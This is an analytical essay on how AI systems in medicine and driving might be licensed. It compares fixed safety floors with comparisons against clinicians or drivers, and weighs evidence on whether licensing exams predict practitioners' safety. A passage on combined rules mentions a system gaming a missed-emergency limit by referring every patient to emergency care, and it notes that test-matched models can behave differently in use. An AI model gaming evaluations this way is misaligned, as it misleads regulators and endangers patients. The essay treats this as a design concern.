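The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, objected to broad claims of "competency". It wanted the agency to evaluate specific clinical tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when to call for help, and to identify where a system is unreliable. This approach is compatible with comparing a device and a clinician on the same task, but it is hard to reconcile with requiring a device to match one overall score, because a device could equal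 the median clinician overall while being much worse at recognizing emergencies.

Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, welcomed the suggested comparators. It had already been recommending them for generated text, where there may be no single correct answer, according to its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The number of cases needed remains a difficulty. The FDA acknowledged that these studies might not be sized around the usual measures of effectiveness, and it asked how large they should be. If two groups are each right 85 percent of the time, a trial with a one-point margin would need nearly 10,000 cases per group just to get a narrow enough confidence interval. Innolitics proposes having a language model grade most of the cases and people check a subsample. That would make large trials affordable,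 but any bias in the grading model would affect the whole result.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, made the more basic criticism that the FDA did not explain how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. Manufacturers normally derive their pass criteria from these requirements, and Lenz thought that explaining how to write them should arguably come before any discussion of how to test. Naming a comparator does not supply the requirements. A company that plans to match the median clinician at treating pain still has to decide whether that means relieving pain, avoiding overdoses or following guidelines, and the median clinician may do well on one and poorly on another.

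### A licensing proposal that grades on a curve

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's requirement for clinical AI uses a licensing exam, but it is still comparative because it measures the AI against the median test-taker. The FDA cites their framework in its paper, according to Innolitics, but would compare AI with the median practicing clinician. The median test-taker is usually a student or resident who has spent months preparing for the exam. That person may know more textbook medicine than a surgeon 20 years into a career but be much less able to run a ward.

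The rule could add roughly 32 points to the pass mark on Step 2 of the USMLE, and it applies to all three Steps. About half of candidates reach the median on any one Step, but some of them fall below it on another, so fewer than half of newly licensed physicians would meet the standard proposed for the software.

The comparison group needs a definition too. Recent test-takers could include graduates of foreign medical schools and people retaking the exam after failing, and including either group would change the median. The median would also change from year to year. If students scored higher because they studied with better AI tutors, an AI system due for renewal could lose its license even though its own performance had not declined.

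Step 1 is awkward because candidates no longer receive a score. A licensing office could handle this in at least three ways:

- It could ask the exam's sponsors for an unpublished median. They still set the pass mark as a number, so they presumably have the scores to calculate one.
- It could use the last published scores, when candidates averaged around 230. But those test-takers become less "recent" every year.
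- It could compare results as candidates now receive them. Most candidates pass, so the median result is a pass, and an AI system would only have to pass as well.

The last option would turn the comparative rule back into a minimum standard for one of the three Steps. The first option seems closest to the proposal's purpose, but outsiders could check the figure only if the sponsors published it.

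### How one bar exam score got four percentiles

A dispute over GPT-4 shows how much the comparison group matters. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which it said was around the 90th percentile of test-takers. Many news reports repeated the claim.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced GPT-4's percentile to a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most law students graduate in spring and take the bar exam in July, so the February group includes many people who failed in July, and its scores are lower. Martínez estimated where the same performance would rank in other groups.

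| Comparison group | GPT-4's overall percentile | GPT-4's percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About 90th | Not estimated here |
| July test-takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last group is closest to the median lawyer entering the profession. GPT-4 was slightly below average overall and poor at the essays compared with this group. Martínez relied on statistical assumptions for some of these estimates because the exam's developer does not publish full score distributions. He also questioned the essay marks because the people who graded GPT-4's answers had not followed the official grading procedure.

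The recalculated percentiles did not affect whether GPT-4 passed. Its score of 298 is well above 270, the highest pass mark that jurisdictions using the exam now require. OpenAI's comparative claim was fragile because it depended on which test-takers were counted, and that choice would also have decided whether GPT-4 met a rule based on the median test-taker. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the dispute is weak evidence of what current models know about the law.

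### Direct comparisons with working professionals

Newer studies compare AI systems with professionals on samples of professional work rather than on exams. The broadest is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses and nurse practitioners but not physicians. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed the tasks themselves. Others in the same occupation then compared the professionals' work with the AI systems' without knowing which was which.

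Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, which covered 220 tasks. The judges rated its work as good as the professional's or better in just under 48 percent of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. If the judges never declared a tie, a system exactly as good as the professionals would score 50 percent, so the later results are strong evidence that these models usually did better on this kind of task.

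Outperforming professionals most of the time is not enough for a license, because a win rate does not measure how bad the losses are. Experts who graded GPT-5's losing work for OpenAI considered most of it usable or merely poor, but they rated about 3 percent of the losses catastrophic, a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis. Since GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, its work was catastrophic on nearly 2 percent of all tasks. A fair comparison would also need the rate for the professionals' own work, which OpenAI did not report.

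Results also depend heavily on the tasks and the rule for success. A month after GDPval appeared, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, built from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, though later systems have done better. The gap between that result and the 48 percent on GDPval the same autumn came from the choice of work as well as the standard. Half of the freelance projects had taken a person more than 11 hours, and many required a set of files that had to work together.

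The best-known comparison of whole medical consultations tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot trained to take a patient's history and suggest diagnoses. In the study, reported in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians by text. Specialists who reviewed the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they rarely consult by text and could not examine anyone. The study is therefore good evidence that AMIE conducted better text consultations than those physicians did, but weaker evidence about how it would compare with them in an ordinary visit.

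In 2025, Microsoft tested a diagnostic system against a comparison group that favored the system even more. The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the system had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. It reached the right diagnosis in at least 80 percent of cases, depending on how much testing the researchers let it order, while 21 practicing physicians averaged 20 percent. But the physicians were generalists working on cases that often call for a specialist, and Microsoft did not let them consult colleagues, search the internet or use AI, restrictions that few physicians treating such patients face.

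Comparisons with real patients have so far produced closer results. Doctronic, the company whose system renews prescriptions in Utah, compared its system with clinicians in 500 telehealth visits. The system and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81 percent of visits. Where they disagreed, expert reviewers preferred the system's answer in 36 percent of cases, the clinician's in 9 percent, and neither in the rest. Doctronic's own researchers ran the study, and measuring agreement cannot detect mistakes that both made.

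Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported in 2026 on 100 patients who talked to AMIE before an urgent primary care appointment, while a physician watched for danger. Reviewers who did not know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the patients' physicians in their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. The physicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Finding no significant difference does not establish non-inferiority, and 100 patients are too few to establish it within most useful margins. With 100 cases in each group instead of 1,000, the interval in the earlier pain-treatment example would run from about −11 to +9 points.

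### Careful drivers and average drivers

Driving offers much more data, because police and insurers already count crashes and no panel has to judge whether a crash was a mistake. The United Kingdom has also written a comparator into law. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

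A careful and competent driver is sober, awake and attentive, whereas the drivers who cause today's crashes include many who are none of these. The law commissions that advised on the legislation had considered a weaker standard, which would have required a self-driving vehicle to be safer than the average human driver. A vehicle could meet that standard by avoiding the crashes that drunk drivers cause, even if it responded worse than an attentive person would to a child running into the road. Like the "reasonably prudent" provider in the model state bill for medical AI, the careful driver is a legal concept, and no one records a crash rate for such drivers.

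Most published figures therefore use the average driver as the benchmark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest record. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared crashes in its first 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's vehicles had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95 percent interval from 39 to 99 percent. The company later reported a reduction of about 90 percent over 127 million miles up to September 2025.

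A person driving a newer car, which often brakes automatically in an emergency, is comparable to a practitioner using AI. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo's advantage was nearly as large against recent models, so it is less likely to be explained by the age of the cars people drive.

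Deaths are too rare to compare with the same confidence. Roughly 1.2 deaths occur per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death, or more if any occurred, to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is lower.

To approximate the careful and competent driver, Waymo's researchers built a computer model of a person who is unimpaired and always watching the road. In 2022 they ran the model and Waymo's software through reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes in Arizona, each time in the position of the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 10 of the crashes and the software avoided 12. This advantage is far smaller than the software's advantage over average drivers, and with only 16 crashes it could easily be due to chance.

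## When a floor and a comparison give different answers

A floor and a comparison usually give the same result for an AI system that is very good or very bad, but they often differ for one in between, especially if it makes different kinds of mistakes from the people it would replace.

### Two systems over 100,000 visits

Suppose a licensing body has records of 100,000 clinic visits handled by clinicians and has tested two AI systems on 100,000 similar visits each. The numbers are invented. A minor error causes brief discomfort, such as an upset stomach from a badly chosen drug. A serious error causes death or lasting injury, such as brain damage from an oxycodone overdose.

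| Measure | Clinicians | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 5,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Serious errors | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Total errors, compared with clinicians | 5,100 | 2,200 (passes) | 6,050 (fails) |
| Serious errors per 1,000 visits, with a limit of 1 | 1 | 2 (fails) | 0.5 (passes) |
| Weighted total if a serious error counts as 10 minor ones | 6,000 | 4,000 (passes) | 6,500 (fails) |
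| Weighted total if a serious error counts as 100 minor ones | 15,000 | 22,000 (fails) | 11,000 (passes) |

System A avoids 3,000 minor errors and adds 100 serious ones, so it beats the clinicians if a serious error counts as fewer than 30 minor ones. System B adds 1,000 minor errors and avoids 50 serious ones, so it beats them if a serious error counts as more than 20. Between 20 and 30, both systems pass. The licensing body therefore has to decide how many minor errors a serious one counts as, because no statistical method can determine that number and agreeing that an overdose is much worse than an upset stomach is not precise enough.

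The limit on serious errors avoids that question because it doesn't count minor errors, so System B would still pass if it made 60,000 of them. The clinicians themselves only just meet the limit. The 95 percent confidence interval for their count of serious errors runs from about 81 to 122, so they would fail if they had to prove that they met the limit, as IDx-DR's manufacturer had to prove that its system met the FDA's.

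### Where the two standards part

System B would meet the limit even at a teaching hospital whose own clinicians make only 20 serious errors per 100,000 visits. Patients there would face fewer serious errors with the clinicians. Licensing boards accept this result for people, since no state denies a new physician a license because the local hospital's physicians are better. The hospital can make that comparison itself when it grants clinical privileges.

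In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue that a less accurate system can be acceptable if it is faster or cheaper. They imagine clinicians assessing 100 patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians are right about 90 patients, with five missed cases and five false alarms. An AI system is right about only 80, with ten missed cases and ten false alarms. But the clinicians diagnose so late that 15 patients die, including ten whose sepsis they correctly identified. The system diagnoses early enough to save everyone whose sepsis it correctly identifies, so at most ten die.

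The example supports counting deaths more than it supports lowering the standard, because the system does better than the clinicians on deaths. Cost raises a harder problem, because a hospital might save money by using a less accurate system to diagnose stomach cancer and spend it on treating broken ankles. A few people would then face a higher risk of undetected cancer so that many others could recover slightly better. Mainz and colleagues acknowledge that many ethicists reject such trades even when the total benefit rises. Their own argument is easiest to defend when money saved on milder conditions is spent on more serious ones.

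System A has the opposite problem, because it makes far fewer errors than the clinicians but twice as many serious ones. Regulators have faced rare but grave failures in driverless cars. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make such mistakes too, but a good average record is not enough to decide whether this one is tolerable. The US highway safety regulator can require a recall over a specific defect, and has not historically considered whether the vehicle reduces risk overall. One recall covered a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

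Where no practitioner is available, a floor can exclude a system that would help. Suppose that among 1,000 people with untreated high blood pressure, an AI system would prevent ten strokes a year and cause three serious drug reactions. It would break a limit of one serious reaction per 1,000 patients, but refusing it would leave those people worse off. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held a workshop on autonomous clinical AI in November 2025 for health systems, insurers, developers, investors and federal agencies. Participants felt strongly that AI should be compared with the care patients now get, not with ideal care, which only about half of patients receive. They also wanted minimum safety floors, and one pointed out that "Cars cannot be sold without seatbelts". Some participants stood to gain from wider adoption, so their agreement on comparing AI with current care is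 weak evidence that the public would accept that standard.

A comparator can also change over time. If the clinicians in the example adopted an AI assistant and their serious errors fell from 100 to 60, a system that makes 80 would lose its license at renewal under the comparison. It would keep its license under the floor, although patients could now get safer care from a clinician.

Malpractice law may raise the comparator further. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that the law will require machine diagnosis as the standard of care once it is demonstrably superior. Berz is more cautious in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, finding a duty to use AI only where institutions endorse it and physicians have enough information to judge when to rely on it. Meanwhile, clinicians might get worse at working unaided, because a reliable tool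 gives them less reason to maintain the skill (Physicians Practice, 2026). A licensing body could avoid both problems by comparing AI systems with clinicians' performance on a fixed date, but that would turn the comparison into a floor.

### The argument for a floor

Supporters of a floor can argue that the state owes the public a fixed level of safety when it permits dangerous work. Patients cannot easily check a practitioner's competence, so they need a license to mean the same thing everywhere. But a floor that is too strict does harm. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) warns that rules written as though no risk were tolerable could keep automated vehicles off the road completely. Similarly, a rule that keeps medical software from a patient who has no physician does little to help her.

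Another premise is that averages hide serious failures. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles deaths among pedestrians. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, told the UK government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers "risk masking important differences". This is a good reason to count serious errors separately, but a comparison can do that too. System A would fail even without a fixed limit if the rule were that a system may make no more serious errors than clinicians do. A fixed limit adds something only when the clinicians' own rate of serious errors is unacceptable or unknown.

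The remaining premise is that developers, patients and courts can know a fixed standard in advance. A company can design for one serious error per 1,000 visits more easily than for "as good as clinicians", which depends on data it may not have. But it may be hard to show that a system meets the number. In a consultation on self-driving vehicles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government decided against a numerical target, partly because early deployments would be too small to give statistically significant results and collision figures would arrive too late to inform the decision to authorize a vehicle. The government instead proposed ten principles, mostly about behavior, such as responding to hazards proactively. Examiners can test behavior beforehand, but the standard behind the principles, "careful and competent", is less precise than a number, and people in the government's public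 workshops often found the phrase ambiguous.

### The argument for a comparison

The first premise of the comparative argument is that a system should be judged by its outcomes against those of the real alternative. If clinicians in some region make 300 serious errors per 100,000 visits, a system that makes 150 would halve the harm while still exceeding the limit. But the real alternative can be hard to identify. Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis may attract passengers from public transport, which is much safer than human-driven cars. A robotaxi as safe as a human driver could therefore increase deaths. Similarly, a clinical system licensed because it is better than no care might attract patients who would otherwise have seen a physician.

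How a system achieves its outcomes may also matter. Koopman and Widen imagine a self-driving car that rolls through stop signs when the junction looks clear, and suppose that this prevents some rear-end collisions and improves safety overall. They expect that people would still consider the risk unreasonable because the car's designers had automated breaking the law.

It also seems wrong to refuse a better system when refusing it would mean more deaths or higher costs. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes modeling by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who found that introducing self-driving cars when they are only slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This is a strong argument against a floor near perfection, but a much weaker one against a modest floor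 that good systems can soon meet. The benefit also has to last, and *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that a software update could introduce a major safety problem after a company has demonstrated an advantage.

Finally, a floor set for people may be too low for a machine used at scale, mainly because copies of a system can repeat one mistake and a developer can spread the cost of an improvement over millions of patients. The total number of errors is a weaker reason. A physician who sees 3,000 patients a year and just meets the limit makes about three serious errors a year, while a system with the same error rate makes 10,000 over ten million visits. But each patient runs the same risk, and physicians at the limit would also make 10,000 errors over that many visits. A licensing body could demand more of software by setting a stricter floor, without requiring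 a comparison.

The British consultation records a similar disagreement. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought that matching a careful and competent driver was too low a standard for such capable machines. Others thought a higher standard would delay the safety benefits, and the government agreed with the second group.

### A floor for critical errors and a comparison for the rest

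A licensing body could set a fixed limit on critical errors and compare the system with clinicians on everything else. Koopman and Widen's proposal for vehicles allows such a rule. It defines acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, which can include limits on particular risks as well as a lower total risk than human drivers pose. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends that the comparison with human drivers cover injuries as well as deaths, and consider whether vulnerable road users face more risk.

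Each part of the rule prevents a way of gaming the other. If the rule limited only missed emergencies, a system could pass by sending every patient to the emergency department, which the FDA's discussion paper would count as harm, according to Innolitics. If it compared only total errors, system A would pass. But both parts depend on test results. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that two models can match on every measure of their test predictions and still perform differently in use, for example because one reacts to a cue absent from the test.

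In the example, system A fails the combined rule because it exceeds the limit on serious errors. System B meets the limit but makes more minor errors than the clinicians. If the rule requires a system to make no more minor errors than they do, neither system gets a license, and patients stay with clinicians who make twice as many serious errors as system B. If the rule allows a margin of two percentage points, system B passes, because its minor error rate is one point higher than the clinicians', with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.2 points. The licensing body still has to decide how many upset stomachs it would accept to prevent an overdose when it sets the margin.

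Someone also has to decide which errors are critical and who chooses the weights. PHTI's workshop report lists how to weight criteria and who sets them as matters to settle. Physicians know more about the consequences of errors, but patients bear them, and patients disagree about which errors are worse. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI describes a proposal to adjust diagnostic software to each patient's tolerance for risk, so that someone who most fears a missed cancer would get more warnings and more false alarms. That could work for an individual diagnosis, but a license needs one rule for everyone. A licensing body could survey patients before writing that rule.

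The rule must also specify whether a system has to pass separately for each group of patients. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 visits involve people with kidney disease, and system B makes 20 of its 50 serious errors among them, while the clinicians make 10. System B halves serious errors overall but doubles them for these patients, and its rate for them, 4 per 1,000 visits, is four times the limit. Under the draft British principles, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but the principles don't define "disproportionate".

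Requiring every group to pass would protect kidney patients, but a small group might have too few visits to show that the system's error rate for that group is below the limit. The licensing body could exclude the group from the system's scope of practice, which would deny its members any benefit. Or it could license the system for them and monitor the results, but those patients would bear the risk while the licensing body gathered the missing evidence. Axios reported that the FDA is considering a similar trade for generative AI devices, accepting less certainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterward.

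## What licensing exam scores show about people

A new physician has no measured rate of serious errors, so a state that licenses her has to predict how safely she will practice, in large part from her exam scores. Advocates of giving AI systems the same exams assume that the scores predict safe practice, at least for people. Some evidence supports this assumption, but less than one might expect for exams that determine who may practice.

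### From answers to safe practice

Validity is how far evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test score. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American associations of researchers and psychologists publish, define validity for a particular use of the scores, so an exam can be valid for one purpose and not for another. The sponsors of Step 1 designed it for licensing decisions, but residency programs also used the scores to rank applicants. This was one reason the sponsors stopped reporting the scores.

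In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that test users state every inference between a candidate's answers and the final decision, and check each one. For a candidate who does well on an exam that includes questions about oxycodone, these are the inferences.

| Inference | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
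| Scoring: from her answers to a score | The answer key is right and the work is her own | She saw some of the questions beforehand |
| Generalization: from this score to her score on other versions of the exam | The questions are a large and fair sample of the subject | This version happened to cover the topics she had just studied |
| Extrapolation: from exam scores to work with patients | Knowledge on paper carries over to the ward | She can list the signs of an overdose but misses them in a patient at 3 a.m. |
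| Decision: from expected performance to a license | People above the pass mark are safe enough, and excluding the others does more good than harm | The pass mark excludes many people who would have practiced safely |

Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for weak evidence for another. Exam sponsors can check the first two with their own data. The 5-point standard error on Step 2, for example, is evidence about generalization. Extrapolation is harder to check because doing so requires information about what people do after the exam.

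Content evidence comes from comparing the exam with the job. Sponsors survey practitioners about their tasks, and experts judge whether the questions cover the knowledge those tasks require. Licensing bodies rely mostly on this kind of evidence. But Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman point out in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts or negotiate.

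Predictive evidence comes from comparing scores with later outcomes, such as patients' deaths or disciplinary action. Evidence about consequences shows what happens when a licensing body uses the scores, including whom it excludes. In 2021, the first-time pass rate on the bar exam was 24 percentage points higher for white law graduates than for Black graduates, according to the American Bar Association. That gap does not prove that the exam measures competence badly, but it makes it more important to know whether the people who failed would have been worse lawyers.

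In *The Validity of Licensure Examinations* (1982), Kane argued that a licensing exam should show that candidates have certain knowledge and skills that safe practice requires, even if it doesn't predict how well they will perform overall. A physician who doesn't know that opioids slow breathing is dangerous, whether or not anyone has linked exam answers on this point to patients' deaths. This argument is a good defense of testing essential knowledge, but a weaker defense of a compensatory total score, since candidates can make up for missing that knowledge with points elsewhere. It also supports only a minimum standard, so anyone who wants to require a median score has to show that higher scores go with better care.

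### Exam scores and patients' deaths

John Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied 60,958 hospital stays for heart attacks or heart failure in Pennsylvania between 2003 and 2009. The attending physicians were 2,525 graduates of foreign medical schools, who have to pass the USMLE to practice in the United States. After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for characteristics of the physicians and hospitals, the researchers found that each additional point on Step 2 of the USMLE was associated with a 0.2 percent relative reduction in mortality, or about 4 percent for each standard deviation (roughly 20 points at the time).

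A second study by Norcini and colleagues, published in *Academic Medicine* in 2024, covered more diseases and included graduates of American schools. It used 196,881 Pennsylvania hospital stays for five conditions, including pneumonia and stroke, under the care of 1,765 family physicians and general internists. The researchers combined the three Step scores into one and again controlled for patient, hospital and physician characteristics. Each standard deviation increase in the combined score was associated with 5.5 percent lower odds of dying in the hospital, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 10 percent. Patients of higher scorers also went home sooner, but the researchers considered the difference too small to matter in practice.

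Several of the researchers worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam. In *Journal Club* (2024), a blog post with a recording, the Sheriff of Sodium spends nearly 45 minutes on objections to the paper.

The third large study concerns board certification rather than the license. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) examined 455,120 hospital stays by Medicare patients treated by 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, physicians who treat only hospital patients. According to the American Board of Internal Medicine's *Certification exam scores for new doctors are associated with fewer deaths*, patients whose hospitalist had scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8 percent less likely to die within seven days of admission and 9 percent less likely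 to return to the hospital within seven days of discharge than patients whose hospitalist had scored in the bottom quarter. The board runs the exam and employed several of the researchers.

This is probably the best designed of the three studies, because it compared hospitalists within the same hospital. High scorers often get jobs at better hospitals, where patients would do well anyway, and comparing colleagues removes most of that advantage. Hospitalists also tend to receive whichever patients arrive during their shifts, so they are less able to pick healthier ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom quarters average about 2.5 standard deviations apart, so the result amounts to roughly 3 percent fewer deaths per standard deviation. That is a little less than in the Pennsylvania studies, but the three results are similar enough that chance is unlikely to explain them all.

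The effects are modest in absolute terms. About 3.5 percent of the patients in the hospitalist study died within a week, so an 8 percent reduction means about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The first Pennsylvania study allows a rough estimate of the difference in patient deaths between a physician at today's Step 2 pass mark of 218 and one at the median of 250. At 0.2 percent per point, the 32-point gap corresponds to about 6 percent fewer deaths. If 50 of every 1,000 patients died under the lower-scoring physician, about 47 would die under the higher-scoring one. The exam's scale has shifted since the physicians in the study took it, so this estimate gives only the order of magnitude. It is still useful because Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would demand roughly that difference of an AI system.

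### Discipline and performance in residency

State medical boards discipline few physicians, so only very large samples can reveal a pattern. Monica Cuddy and colleagues (2017) followed 164,725 graduates of American medical schools, 2,205 of whom (1.3 percent) had received at least one disciplinary action. A Step 2 score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 25 percent lower odds of discipline. After accounting for Step 2 scores, the researchers found no association between Step 1 scores and discipline, which suggests that clinical knowledge matters more for discipline than knowledge of the underlying science.

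Boards discipline physicians for bad treatment, but also for substance abuse and sexual misconduct, which pharmacology questions don't test for. The score may partly reflect diligence, since a high score takes months of steady work. More direct evidence about conduct predicts discipline better. Maxine Papadakis and colleagues (2005) compared 235 disciplined physicians with 469 others from the same medical schools. The disciplined group had about three times the odds of having a record of unprofessional behavior in medical school. Poor grades and low admission test scores were less strongly associated with discipline.

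A test of how candidates behave with patients can also help predict later complaints. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 physicians in Ontario and Quebec who had taken a Canadian licensing exam in which actors played patients. Over the next 2 to 12 years, 17 percent of them received at least one complaint that the authorities upheld or kept on file after investigating. Physicians who had scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38 percent more such complaints. The USMLE has not included a comparable test since 2021.

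The evidence that exam scores predict performance in residency is weaker. William McGaghie and colleagues (2011) compared USMLE scores with trainees' measured skill at tasks such as placing a tube in a large vein or interpreting heart sounds. The correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.29, so even at best the scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in skill. A physician can evidently know a lot of medicine and still perform such tasks poorly. But supervisors' judgment isn't always a better guide. The hospitalist study found no association between residency programs' ratings of their trainees and patients' outcomes. Supervisors may be reluctant to give low ratings to people they work with every day, a problem that computer scoring avoids.

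### Lawyers with and without a bar exam

Legal work has no outcome measure equivalent to a death rate, so most research on the bar exam uses discipline. Markovic (2022), in *Protecting the Guild or Protecting the Public?*, reviews research by Jeffrey Kinsler, who found that Tennessee lawyers who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, found that lower scores were associated with more discipline throughout lawyers' careers in California, and warned that a lower pass mark would probably increase misconduct. However, they had no actual bar exam scores and estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admission test results at the lawyer's law school, as ABA Journal's *Does California make it too difficult to pass the bar?* explains, so their result may partly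 reflect differences between schools.

A study of Connecticut lawyers by Leslie Levin and colleagues examined law school grades and rank as well as bar results, and found that only grades and rank had independent effects on discipline. Muller replies on his blog, Excess of Democracy, that failing the bar exam does predict discipline in the same data when the analysis leaves out grades and rank. Both findings can be right, because exam results help predict discipline, but a state that already knows a candidate's grades and school learns little more from them.

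Discipline is also a poor measure of legal competence. Only 4 percent of the Connecticut violations concerned competence, and many of the others involved things like unreturned phone calls or mishandled fees. Family and criminal lawyers in small offices attract more complaints than corporate lawyers, whatever their scores. Researchers who compared states' pass marks with discipline records from 2013 to 2018 found no evidence that higher pass marks reduced misconduct, according to Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?*

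Another group of researchers, including David Faigman and Jenny Kwon of UC Law SF, tried to measure lawyers' work more directly. They obtained the first-attempt exam scores of 524 new lawyers in Nevada and asked supervisors, peers and judges to rate the lawyers from 1 to 5 on 26 skills. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on the exam received ratings that were, on average, 4 percent higher from judges, 2 percent higher from supervisors and no higher from peers. The researchers concluded that the exam does not meaningfully predict effectiveness. That seems right for the peers' ratings but may be too harsh for the judges', because 4 percent is 0.2 points on a scale where most ratings probably fell near the top. The lawyers also nominated their own raters, which probably kept out some unfavorable opinions.

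Some states have admitted lawyers without a bar exam, which allows a comparison that American medicine lacks. In the 1980s, four small states abolished the "diploma privilege", which had let graduates of a local law school practice without taking the exam. Rozema (2021), in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?*, used lawyers in neighboring states as a control group. For the first ten years, lawyers received public sanctions at similar rates whether or not they had taken the exam. Within 25 years, the new requirement had reduced the share of lawyers with a sanction from 5.1 to 3.9 percent, according to the conclusion reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021).

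It would be odd if a test of legal knowledge had no visible effect while the knowledge was fresh but had one in the second decade. All four states also introduced an ethics exam at about the same time, which could explain some of the difference.

Wisconsin still lets graduates of its two law schools practice without taking the bar exam, a rule known as diploma privilege. Markovic found that Wisconsin lawyers drew 7.4 complaints a year per 100 lawyers between 2015 and 2017, against an average of 7.3 across the states with data. Authorities charged them with misconduct about half as often as the average. This national comparison is weak because complaint rates ranged from 4.2 in Delaware to 17.8 in Arizona, and much of that spread must come from differences in how states handle complaints. A comparison within Wisconsin is more convincing, and it found the same rate of public discipline among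 lawyers admitted with and without the exam. These results suggest that a state can do without a bar exam if it trusts its law schools, but they provide little evidence about people who have neither a law degree nor an exam result.

### The people who never practice

A licensing body most wants to know what would have happened if it had licensed the people who failed. Almost no study can measure this, because those people don't practice. Researchers can observe people who failed once and passed later, but these people may differ from those who gave up. Some candidates never pass because they can't afford to take more time off work to study, and there is no reason to assume they would have been worse lawyers.

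Studying only successful candidates also makes an exam look less informative than it is. Suppose scores and later performance correlate at 0.5 among everyone who might apply. If admissions and exams leave a group whose scores are half as spread out, the correlation within that group falls to about 0.28, even though the underlying relationship hasn't changed. The modest results among physicians are therefore compatible with a larger difference between physicians and people who could never have passed, but they don't prove it exists.

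These studies also do not show what the pass mark should be. The Pennsylvania results show a gradual improvement with each point and do not suggest that care becomes unsafe at a score of 217.

### What examiners take for granted about a person

A state can rely on a few days of exams because it already knows a lot about anyone who sits down to take them.

A candidate for a license has had years of training under people who could see her mistakes. Practicing physicians have completed medical school and residency and passed the exam, so research on them measures the combined result of all three. Lawyers get less supervised practice, but law school does some of the same screening. In New York, law school grades, adjusted for the school's selectivity, correlated at 0.68 with bar exam scores.

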